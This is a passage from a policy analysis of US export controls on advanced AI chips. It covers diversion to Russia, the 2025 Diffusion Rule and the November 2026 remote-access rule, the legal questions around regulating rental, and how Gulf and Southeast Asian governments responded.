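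WireScreen also found trade records of Runli Tech shipping semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years, so it is a real supplier. The records do not establish that the 80 servers it offered reached Russia. Runli Tech may not have had them, because resellers sometimes advertise stock they only hope to get. Runli Tech declined to comment.

On 19 November, the day the new American rule took effect, the company warned customers that having chips in Malaysia or Hong Kong "no longer guarantees the possibility of legal re-export". Sending a B300 from Malaysia to Russia already required an American licence before the rule. What the rule changed was that it made getting chips into Malaysia harder, which gives a reseller who depends on Malaysian stock good reason to worry.

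India, Serbia and Turkey are not among the five countries for which BIS added licence requirements, although the largest documented shipment went through India. This makes sense if BIS chose the five mainly with Chinese buyers in mind, but it means the rule does less to prevent diversion to Russia than its coverage of D:5 countries might suggest.

### Russian and Chinese demand

Russia is working on a much smaller scale than China. In November 2021, before the invasion, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers included three machines belonging to Yandex, Russia's main search company, with about 3,800 Nvidia A100s between them. Sber's Christofari Neo had over 700 more. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e, so the four machines had around 1,400 H100e, and both companies have presumably added more since. The 2024 shipments from India alone contained more than five times the computing power of those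 four machines.

ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese companies was about 2.8 million H100e. If the Indian shipments had continued at the same rate from April 2024 until the end of November 2026, which nobody has shown, Russia would have received about 57,000 H100s, or 2 percent of the Chinese figure. The true number could be higher if several sellers of that size were active at once, but it would take very many to match the Chinese figure.

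WireScreen states that Russia is not developing frontier AI models and uses advanced chips mainly to support its defence industry. Russian companies do build large models. Sber says it trained GigaChat 3 Ultra, released in 2025, from scratch. The model has about 700 billion weights, slightly more than DeepSeek's V3, but V3 was a year old by then, and Russian developers were following an approach that others had already published.

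Other Russian companies start from Chinese models. T-Bank, a large Russian online bank, built its T-Pro models on Qwen, which Alibaba lets anyone download and adapt for free. This saves T-Bank most of the computing power it would need to train a model from scratch, because Alibaba has already done that training. Restricting Chinese access to computing power could therefore slow Russian AI as well, by delaying the models that Russian companies adapt. This may well affect those companies more than any restriction on the computing power they rent themselves.

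Russia depends on China for hardware too. WireScreen cites an estimate that China supplies 88 percent of Russia's advanced chips by value, though some of these are probably American chips that Chinese companies resell. RBC-Ukraine describes an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, which found that Nvidia H100s and H200s had been reaching Russia through Chinese shell companies. When the scandal over Nvidia's exports broke in autumn 2026, the Chinese middlemen reportedly ran out of stock and tried to order from an independent American IT company, which refused because it feared prosecution. If that account is right, Russian buyers get chips through the same supply chain that serves China's black market, and a shortage in China affects them quickly.

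### Do Russian organisations rent?

The investigations by Bloomberg, Yle and WireScreen all concern goods. None documents a Russian organisation renting restricted chips from a cloud provider in a third country, as INF Tech did in Jakarta. This is only weak evidence that Russians do not rent, because the investigations rely on customs records and sellers' advertisements, and a rental leaves no customs record. Chinese rentals became public largely through investor filings and interviews with people involved in the deals. A cloud provider renting to Russians would have strong reasons to avoid both.

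There is some reason to think that Russian rentals are fewer and smaller. A multi-year lease requires regular payments through banks that are wary of Russian customers, while buying a server requires only one payment. A provider can also cut off a tenant as soon as a government complains. Russian buyers evidently imported thousands of H100s, which makes renting less necessary. But a Russian developer needs so few chips that a shell company in Dubai could rent them without attracting much attention.

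The argument for closing the rental route therefore has to depend on China. The Russian evidence strongly supports better enforcement against diversion, since servers did reach Russia and some Nvidia chips ended up in weapons. Russian renting is a plausible future problem, but there is little evidence of it so far. It could grow if enforcement improves, because Russian buyers who can no longer import servers would have more reason to rent them.

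### Russian tenants under the November rule

Russia falls under the 2026 remote-access rule because it is a D:5 country. The rule requires a licence when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s. The size of that threshold fits Morrison Foerster's description of the chip controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the compute available to companies headquartered in China.

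A cluster on the scale of the Indian shipments would exceed this limit about tenfold, so the rule would apply to a Russian company that tried to rent one openly. Many military uses need far less computing power. A developer can train a model that recognises vehicles from a drone's camera on a few dozen chips or fewer. Even a large language model could be trained below the limit. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster just under the threshold would take four to five months to perform as many operations as DeepSeek used to train V3. That would be far too slow for a company competing with the leading American developers, but it might suit a Russian developer that is content to be two years behind.

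The rule's reach also depends on whether providers must count customers together or separately. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country and in another to "companies". If a provider must add up all such customers in a data centre, a Russian firm renting 50 chips would fall under the rule wherever a large Chinese tenant had already used up the allowance. If each customer has its own allowance, the same firm could rent those chips almost anywhere. Counting customers together would cover many more Russian tenants, but only in buildings they share with Chinese ones, so a Russian customer could avoid the rule by choosing a provider with no Chinese customers.

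## What the US rules cover and leave open

The United States has written two sets of rules for AI chips in third countries. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how many chips most countries could import, regardless of who would use them. The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets no national limits and depends mainly on where the user is headquartered. Some rentals to Chinese companies that the Diffusion Rule would probably have allowed now need a licence.

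### The Diffusion Rule

In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that sending advanced models or large numbers of chips abroad always carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and in an allied country with good export controls. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. But BIS also thought American developers might need large clusters abroad, and that foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would miss. So it tried to keep the largest clusters in low-risk countries while letting the rest of the world have enough chips for everything except frontier AI.

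The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- Buyers in 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Norway and Taiwan, could generally get chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- D:5 countries and Macau stayed under the existing restrictions, with a presumption of denial.
- Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, to last until the end of 2027. This middle tier included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, but also Poland, Switzerland and Israel.

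BIS would presume approval of licences for a middle-tier country until the country reached its allocation, then deny them. A government that gave Washington security assurances could receive up to double its allocation. Buyers could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) by notifying BIS instead of applying for a licence.

Larger projects needed approved status for their data centres. A company from an allied country could get one approval for the whole world, but it could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied tier and no more than 7 percent in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Other companies could apply country by country. Their limit in each country rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, which BIS calculated to be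 roughly a year behind what the most advanced training would require.

Approved operators had to vet their staff for ties to Chinese government bodies and stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. They also had to report twice a year on the chips in each building and use server rooms without windows.

BIS also limited rental, but only for the largest training jobs. An approved data centre could not use more than 10²⁶ operations to train an unpublished model for a company from outside the allied tier. Ordinary commercial customers could still rent chips for smaller training jobs and for inference. BIS wrote that it would prohibit renting for inference only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.

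These limits would have affected two of the known Chinese rentals differently. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta would need about a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations. At the B200's rating, they amount to 83 million TPP, which is too many for the small-order exception but only about a tenth of Indonesia's allocation, so Indosat could probably have got a licence for them. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly plans to use in Malaysia come to 1.3 billion TPP, more than one and a half times Malaysia's allocation. The national cap would have stopped that project unless the provider had approved status or Malaysia had negotiated a larger allocation.

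BIS claimed the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. SIA (2025), the trade association for American chipmakers, called that "simply incorrect". It complained that the Biden administration had finished the rule in its last days without formally consulting the industry, and that BIS had lacked accurate data. Morrison Foerster notes that allied governments also protested. In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the caps were never tested in practice.

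The withdrawal also created confusion because BIS had moved an older restriction into the Diffusion Rule. Exporters asked whether they still needed licences for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and a year later BIS told them that they did. In the same guidance, BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

### What now needs a licence

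BIS describes the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule refers throughout to "super intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence", but it means the same hardware.

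A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to D:5 or Macau customers. This includes any customer that is headquartered in one of those places or whose ultimate parent is, and it includes access through an intermediary. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by deliberately not asking.

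The requirement also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a licence even if they had no part in the original sale.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are "linked" if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and the limit applies to their combined total. BIS also removed an allowance that normally exempts foreign-made goods with little American content, so an American chip is still covered when it is built into a Malaysian server.

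Data centres that already rented this much to D:5 customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so it could still change the details.

### Working out the threshold

The number of chips that reach the threshold depends on the model:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

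12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

This is far stricter than the Diffusion Rule's limit on rental. A cluster of 12 million TPP, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The new limit also covers inference, because BIS aims to restrict computing power used for "training or running" advanced models. A Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore only to answer customers' questions may now need a licence.

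INF Tech's lease in Jakarta covers 32 racks of 72 chips each. Each rack has 2.6 million TPP, so the lease totals 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. Four racks, at 10.4 million TPP, would fall below the threshold, and five, at 13 million, would exceed it.

Indosat must therefore get a licence, end the lease, or limit INF Tech to four racks and find other customers for the remaining 28 before 17 February. In 90 days, four racks could perform about half the operations DeepSeek needed to train V3. The cut would be severe for a company training its own large models, but perhaps tolerable for one adapting existing models for banks and hospitals.

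The threshold will become stricter as chips improve, unless BIS raises it. In 2022 a company needed 758 of Nvidia's best chips to reach the threshold. With B200s, it needs fewer than five racks. If a single rack eventually exceeds 12 million TPP, the rule will cover ordinary business computing. BIS would then have to process many more applications about customers of little interest to it.

### Licences for five more countries

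Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if every customer there is local. This requirement is separate from the limits on rental. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

According to Stan, companies headquartered in the United States do not need these licences for their own data centres but must file monthly reports. Oracle can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The security argument for the exemption is that Washington can supervise and punish American companies more easily, but it also benefits American cloud providers. The exemption does not cover renting out computing power, so Oracle, like any other company, would need a licence to supply ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP in Johor.

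BIS also warned governments that "tolerate evasion". Possible consequences include restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status in the US export control system. Companies involved in the evasion could be added to the Entity List or face a temporary export ban. Which governments the warning covers depends on what "tolerate" means. Malaysia did not prohibit Chinese companies from renting chips, but the United States did not prohibit it before November either.

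In the rule, BIS also tightened the checks that factories must make before producing or packaging advanced chips for designers in countries that need licences. Without tighter checks, a Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia chips in a third country might order chips of its own design there.

| | Diffusion Rule | 2026 remote-access rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National limit on chips | 790 million TPP for most countries until the end of 2027 | None |
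| Where chips need a licence | Worldwide, with an exception for 18 allies | D:5 and two older country groups that cover the Gulf states, plus five countries |
| Renting for training | Approved data centres could not exceed 10²⁶ operations for customers from outside the allied tier | Licence needed above 12 million TPP for D:5 and Macau customers |
| Renting for inference | Allowed | Counts towards the 12 million TPP |
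| Exporting unpublished model weights | Licence needed above 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions | No equivalent control |
| Status | Never enforced | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Under the Diffusion Rule, a swing state such as Malaysia knew roughly how many chips it could expect through 2027, though it had reason to think the number too low. The new rule sets no national limit, but supply depends on licences that Washington can delay or refuse. This gives the United States more bargaining power and makes data centres harder to plan.

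### What remains outside the rule

The clearest omission from the rules is data centres inside the United States, whose chips are never exported. These data centres probably supply about an eighth of the American computing power that Chinese companies rent.

The Diffusion Rule covered these data centres to a limited extent. BIS warned American cloud providers to be suspicious if the US subsidiary of a company from outside the allied tier wanted to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The subsidiary might send the weights to its parent abroad, which would have required a licence. The warning lost its purpose in November, when BIS abolished the control on weights. An ordinary Chinese company can now generally rent a large cluster in Virginia, train a model and download it without anyone needing an export licence. The law on such rentals is looser than the Biden administration intended.

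BIS also deliberately exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users, because it does not think they pose the same threat. That is reasonable for the software itself, but the chips that run it can also train a language model. ByteDance and Alibaba, which both depend on recommender systems, are among the largest Chinese renters of foreign chips. A provider can be sure that the exemption applies only if it knows what its customer is running, and providers generally do not check.

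The exemption's effect depends on what evidence BIS demands. If a customer's written assurance is enough, the exemption could cover a large part of ByteDance's rented computing power. If BIS requires audits, or makes companies keep recommender chips separate from the rest, the exemption would cover much less. Morrison Foerster also notes that it is unclear how the exemption fits with the 90-day deadline for existing services.

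The threshold also does not cover small rentals, so the rule restricts training more effectively than inference. A Chinese company could rent modest amounts of computing power in several unconnected data centres. It could not train a very large model this way, but it could serve many customers.

Renting also remains somewhat easier than buying. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its controls on shipments. But it will consider applications to rent to D:5 customers case by case, while it still presumes denial of applications to ship chips to Chinese companies' own data centres in third countries. The difference may matter little if officials refuse most rental applications, but if they approve many, Chinese companies will still have a reason to rent.

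### Whether BIS may regulate rental

Congress gave BIS authority over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of "items", meaning goods, software and technology. That definition does not cover computing services, although BIS has separate powers over Americans who support certain weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS told providers in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The new rule narrows that position but does not explicitly abandon it.

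BIS did this by regulating the chip instead of the service. Its legal position looks strong for new shipments, because export rules have long restricted goods according to their intended use. For example, a seller needs a licence to ship a machine tool to a missile factory, whether or not missile design is regulated as a service. BIS now applies the same reasoning to chips intended for lease to a Chinese company.

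BIS's position is weaker for chips that companies installed abroad before November. BIS can argue that a transfer includes a change in an item's use or user, so a data centre makes a transfer when it gives a Chinese customer access. A provider could answer that no transfer has occurred because it owns the same chips, in the same building, and still uses them to rent out computing power. It could also argue that if a Chinese tenant was not receiving an item in 2014, it is not receiving one now. Finally, the provider could point to the May 2026 guidance, which told legitimate operators to carry on.

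This is one reason to doubt BIS's claims about earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Two official opinions supported a company that leased chips to Tencent in 2025, so it would be hard to justify treating the lease as a violation after the fact unless the seller or provider had misled someone about the customer.

The penalty for missing the February deadline avoids much of this difficulty. BIS threatens to restrict future shipments to the data centre, which it clearly has the power to do. A provider with the better legal argument about its existing chips might therefore still give in, because it needs the next generation. A court is also unlikely to settle the matter soon, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

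New legislation would remove the doubt. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. That headline is premature, because the Senate and the president would also have to approve the bill. If it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again. Members of Congress have also proposed a Cloud Security Act aimed at the same gap.

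BIS can put conditions on new exports without the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would make its legal authority over older chips abroad much more secure, and without the bill it could do little about ordinary commercial rentals in Virginia. Opponents of the November rule can cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power it has now used, since the bill's supporters would otherwise hardly need a law. This is limited evidence, because Congress sometimes confirms a power that an agency already has, and because the bill would go further than the rule by covering chips that never leave the United States.

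The rule may reduce the pressure on Congress to pass a bill. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed it as "an important step" in a statement titled *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Legislators who believe the loophole is closed have less reason to work on a bill to close the part that is still open.

### Whether providers can identify their customers

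BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Banks have done similar know-your-customer checks for decades to detect money laundering and sanctions evasion, and they still miss cases despite having large compliance departments.

Cloud providers have one advantage over banks because few of their customers are big enough to matter. At the $3 per chip-hour in the Datasection contracts, renting 333 B200s costs almost $9 million a year. A provider can afford to investigate a customer who spends that much, and usually negotiates with them in person. The rule would be far harder to apply if the threshold were ten chips.

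Ownership can still be hard to trace. The reported Tencent contracts went through a Tokyo intermediary, and ByteDance rented chips in Norway through a subsidiary in Singapore. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL might know only about Speedmatrix. The rule covers indirect access, so someone in such a chain has to find out about Alibaba and tell the others.

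Providers must investigate Chinese ownership and control, but the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The requirement may not cover a company with Chinese founders and investors but a real head office in Singapore, or one that has moved its headquarters out of China. BIS will have to decide when such a move is genuine, and providers will want that decision before they sign five-year leases.

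The threshold is also hard to apply to shared capacity. Many providers keep a pool of chips and assign them to customers by the hour. TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do. If a customer used 3,000 B200s every Sunday and none on other days, its peak would be nine times the threshold, but its weekly average would be only slightly above it. A provider that sells access to a finished model may not assign particular chips to a customer at all. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the way providers add up usage as subjects for industry comments.

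Providers can check a limit on quantity fairly easily without intruding on customers' privacy, because they can compare a tenant's metered usage with the threshold without reading its code or data. The recommender exemption makes checking harder, because the provider needs to know what a tenant is doing if the tenant claims it. Inspection would be unpopular with every other customer, and it may reveal little, since recent Nvidia chips can encrypt data even while processing it.

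BIS also has to check the providers, and it has several hundred employees for all US export controls, from chips to machine tools. In August 2026 it was still working out where Chinese companies rented chips, and it blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after opening an investigation into the company. It expected the Diffusion Rule to generate about 800 extra filings. The new rule brings applications from existing providers, all due in the same 90 days, as well as licences for five countries and monthly reports from American companies.

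BIS will probably have to concentrate on a few large companies. This could work reasonably well, because Nvidia and the main server makers know who receives most new chips, and listed cloud companies such as Datasection and Nscale have a lot to lose from being blacklisted. Small private operators are harder to deter, because the threat of losing future chips means little to a company set up to serve one tenant until its machines wear out.

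So the rule should work against large, open leases to well-known Chinese companies, which make up most of the documented cases. It will work less well against customers who hide their ownership, and BIS is unlikely to find many of them without help from host governments or server vendors.

### The loss of intelligence

Another objection to restricting rental is that US intelligence agencies would lose the visibility into Chinese developers that Tan's Carnegie article describes. Those developers might turn to smuggled or Chinese-made chips instead.

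Even without access to a customer's data, a provider knows how many chips the customer uses, when a long training run starts and ends, and whether the customer suddenly needs more chips. An agency could use this information to judge how far behind Chinese developers are, which is otherwise hard to establish. With the customer's files, the agency could also learn about training methods and perhaps obtain the model.

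But this view depends mainly on American providers, and Indosat, Datasection, Nscale and Aolani Cloud are not American. Oracle is American, so its cluster in Johor supports the objection much better. Chinese developers appear to avoid American surveillance where they can, so the work they put on an American cloud is probably what they least mind exposing.

It is also unclear how much the government learned from the old arrangement. Intelligence agencies may have known more about foreign rentals than they shared with BIS. But BIS writes the rules, so information it never received is a weak reason to leave them unchanged.

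Licensing can supply some of the same information. Before November, a Malaysian provider could lease thousands of chips to a Chinese company without telling any American agency. Now it has to identify the customer to get a licence. The Diffusion Rule listed "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of chips among the general benefits of licensing. An application reveals far less than surveillance would, and applicants can lie. But licensing covers foreign providers, about which American agencies probably knew least.

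This benefit disappears if BIS refuses nearly every application, because providers will stop applying and their Chinese customers will go elsewhere. The objection is therefore stronger against a complete ban than against licensing. It would justify approving some leases with American providers, provided the companies report usage and can cut the customer off.

The rule treats American and foreign providers with Chinese tenants the same. Oracle needs the same licence as Indosat, although the United States could learn more about Oracle's customers and have them cut off more quickly. BIS decides applications case by case, so it could treat the two kinds of provider differently. The law still permits most Chinese rentals inside the United States, where American agencies can monitor them most easily.

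## How swing states have responded to restriction and to conditional access

BIS has too few staff to inspect data centres across Southeast Asia, so its November 2026 rule will work much better if host governments help. Supporters of restriction expect these governments to help because they need American chips, while critics expect them to resent the pressure and buy from China instead.

Washington can supply chips to swing states in three broad ways. It can cap the number each country receives, as the Diffusion Rule would have done. It can attach conditions to sales, as it does in the Gulf. Or it can let local companies buy freely, as it roughly did in Southeast Asia until November 2026.

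| Approach | Where and when | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caps | Most of the world, announced January 2025 | Protests, then withdrawal before the caps limited any shipment |
| Conditional access | UAE and Saudi Arabia, since 2023 | Security promises, investment pledges and large approvals |
| Open sale | Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, until November 2026 | Rapid growth on American chips, with many Chinese tenants |

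The caps provide the least evidence of how swing states respond to restriction. The Trump administration dropped them after four months, before any country had used up its allocation and had to choose between waiting and buying from Huawei, so neither side can use the episode to show how countries behave under a cap. European commissioners objected on the day BIS announced the caps, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that customers in the middle tier would look to China. But complaints about a rule that has not taken effect are partly bargaining, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in renting out its chips.

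### What the Gulf states gave for their chips

Since 2023, sellers have needed American licences to send advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The first big deal involved G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Two months later G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments.

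Microsoft then announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Smith joined the board. The two companies signed a binding security agreement that gave assurances to both governments. Later that year Washington licensed chips for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE. According to Axios, Microsoft had to keep out staff from arms-embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List.

G42 did give something up, but perhaps less than it seemed. Lunate, an investment firm, reportedly took over the fund that had held the Chinese shares, so the shares may only have moved from one Abu Dhabi firm to another. The promises also covered only G42, and Emirati telecoms operators kept using Huawei equipment.

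The Trump administration agreed to much larger numbers of chips for the UAE. During the president's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run the data centres. Reuters reported a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the UAE promised to tighten its protections against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

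Actual approvals have come more slowly:

| Approval | Recipient | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under Biden | Microsoft, in the UAE | 21,500 A100-equivalents | about 7,000 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | 60,400 A100-equivalents | about 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42 | up to 35,000 GB300s | about 80,000 |
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | up to 35,000 GB300s | about 80,000 |

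The figures in the last two rows count each GB300 as one Blackwell chip and would double if the Commerce Department meant Nvidia's two-chip units. G42's approval covers about a third of the 100,000 chips it was supposed to get each year. The full 500,000 chips would supply over 1.1 million H100e a year, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute that Chinese companies rent.

G42's 35,000 chips amount to about 1.26 billion TPP. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole UAE 1.58 billion if the country had doubled its allocation by giving security assurances. G42 could have received this order under the caps, but not a second one of the same size unless it won approved status for its data centres. The two policies differ more in how much a country can buy once it has met their conditions than in whether they impose any.

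Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, had less to give up because it was founded only in 2025. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said it will not buy Huawei equipment. But Huawei runs a cloud region in Riyadh, and the state oil company Aramco has run DeepSeek's model in its own data centre. The Commerce Department said both November approvals depended on "rigorous" security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish those requirements.

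Most of the public evidence on compliance comes from the companies themselves. Microsoft has reported how many chips it holds in the UAE and which developers' models run on them. None of the large known smuggling cases involves its site there, which is mildly reassuring. But Yle found that firms in the UAE were among those selling Nvidia products to Russia, and a security agreement for G42's server rooms does not restrict other companies, such as trading firms in Dubai.

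Money may have influenced the chip approvals as much as security did. The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. Malaysia, for example, could not offer investment on this scale. The New York Times reported that an Emirati state-backed fund used a cryptocurrency from the Trump family's company for a $2 billion investment while the chip talks were under way. The White House denied any connection. Because so much money was involved, outsiders cannot tell how much the security promises influenced the approvals.

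G42 began dropping Chinese suppliers after Washington required licences for its chips and before Microsoft invested. That order of events is better evidence that restriction can win concessions. Tan's article for Carnegie argues more generally that chips can win concessions, but they can do so only where a buyer would otherwise go without them. For three years a Malaysian company needed no licence, so Washington had little to offer in return for concessions.

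### What Southeast Asian governments did before November 2026

Singapore did the most to investigate diversion. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, describes a wider police and customs investigation that began the same month and included Megaspeed. That June, Singapore let BIS officials inspect the company's goods and documents. Singapore issued a stern warning to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, for giving police inaccurate information, and barred her from returning. The United States suspects her of being a Chinese spy, which China denies, but Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

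Singapore had a limited view of the chips billed there. Tham reports that in 2025 it accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but only about 1 percent of the chips in use, because sellers ship most of the chips billed to Singapore directly to other countries. Senator McCormick told the Senate hearing that a good part of Nvidia's Singapore revenue came from remote access, but Tham's figures suggest that the revenue mostly reflects where companies send the invoice. Singaporean officials can question the company that pays and check its paperwork, but most of the servers never pass through Singapore's port.

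Singapore said it had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in its 2025 investigation, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required exporters to get a permit before sending American AI chips out of the country. It announced the rule within days of press reports that the United States was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, which the Commerce Department later shelved. The rule looks like a response to that threat, although there had also been allegations of smuggling earlier in the year.

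Malaysia's permit rule does not seem to have worked very well. SemiAnalysis estimated that China would import $11 billion or more of suspicious servers from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026, after the rule began. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was still asking customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips. Customs cannot easily answer because importers need no licence to bring AI chips in, as Teoh explains, and officials cannot tell how many chips have left without knowing how many arrived. Malaysian law also did not require data centres to identify their end users, and the permit did not cover rental.

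Indonesia and Thailand took fewer publicly documented steps, and neither is publicly known to have introduced a permit for AI chips comparable to Malaysia's during this period.

Open sale therefore got Southeast Asian companies to build on American chips, which was one aim of Jensen Huang and other supporters of wide export. But it gave governments little reason to find out who was using the chips, and the one clear tightening of controls came after a threat.

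### Investment and the share reserved for Chinese customers

Data centres have become central to Malaysia's economic plans. Teoh puts approved investment in data centres and cloud services at RM1.25 billion in 2021, or 0.4 percent of all approved investment. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts it at RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35.2 percent, in the first nine months of 2026. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) gives a total of RM385.7 billion, or $92 billion, from 2021 to mid-2026.

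Malaysia's figures are for approved investment, and much of the money may never be spent. The 117 data centres in the government's count could eventually draw about 23.5 gigawatts, but industry estimates put the country's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 6 percent of that. Approvals also slowed before the American rule, from RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, an average of RM47.9 billion a quarter, to RM27.7 billion in the third quarter. If they fall again at the end of the year, the American rule may not be the only cause.

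Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. If all of that capacity powered AI chips, it would support about 470,000 to 930,000 H100e, using the ratios applied to SemiAnalysis's estimate. The higher figure would account for every Nvidia chip that Chinese companies appear to rent in third countries, including Norway, Japan and Australia. Part of the capacity must therefore power ordinary servers for shopping, video and social media, which the new rule mostly does not restrict.

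There is less evidence about future projects. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance and reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built. Operators sometimes reserve power they may not need, because fixing the price early can be worth more than the penalty for not using it, so some of the capacity that the new rule appears to eliminate was probably speculative.

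Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of capacity in Southeast Asia at 32 to 63 percent. The range may be this wide because "China-linked" can mean that a Chinese company owns the building, supplies the equipment or rents the chips. BIS restricts these differently.

Nvidia already had its own limit, which requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer, Teoh reports. A partner with 10,000 B200s could have rented up to 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. BIS now requires a licence for more than about 333. Operators who planned around Nvidia's limit have to replace nearly all of those tenants or apply for a licence.

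Lenders reacted before BIS had published anything. Bankers in Malaysia said that about half of financing deals for new data centres had stalled by 13 November, and one warned that "no lender will touch you" once an American investigation begins. YTL Power, which holds the data-centre business of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, lost an eighth of its market value within a week as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. A bank can require a borrower to name its tenants before releasing money, so pressure from lenders may reach private operators that BIS cannot.

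### How host governments reacted

On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his government was not investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, because it had no credible evidence or formal request from abroad. Three days later his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking for re-exports. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that on 18 November, two days after BIS announced the rule, he said data-centre operators should comply with it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was also still asking Washington what the rule meant for services to third parties.

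When BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia told data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. This goes further than the American listing, which restricts supplies to those companies. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Johari told parliament on 1 December that his officials could not enforce the controls without knowing who had bought the chips, and that he asked Washington for the names.

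That is a big change in three weeks, and it supports the view that restriction leads governments to cooperate. Malaysia lacks the import records, so its request for names may be sincere, though it can also be read as an excuse. Washington could easily test the government's sincerity by sending the names.

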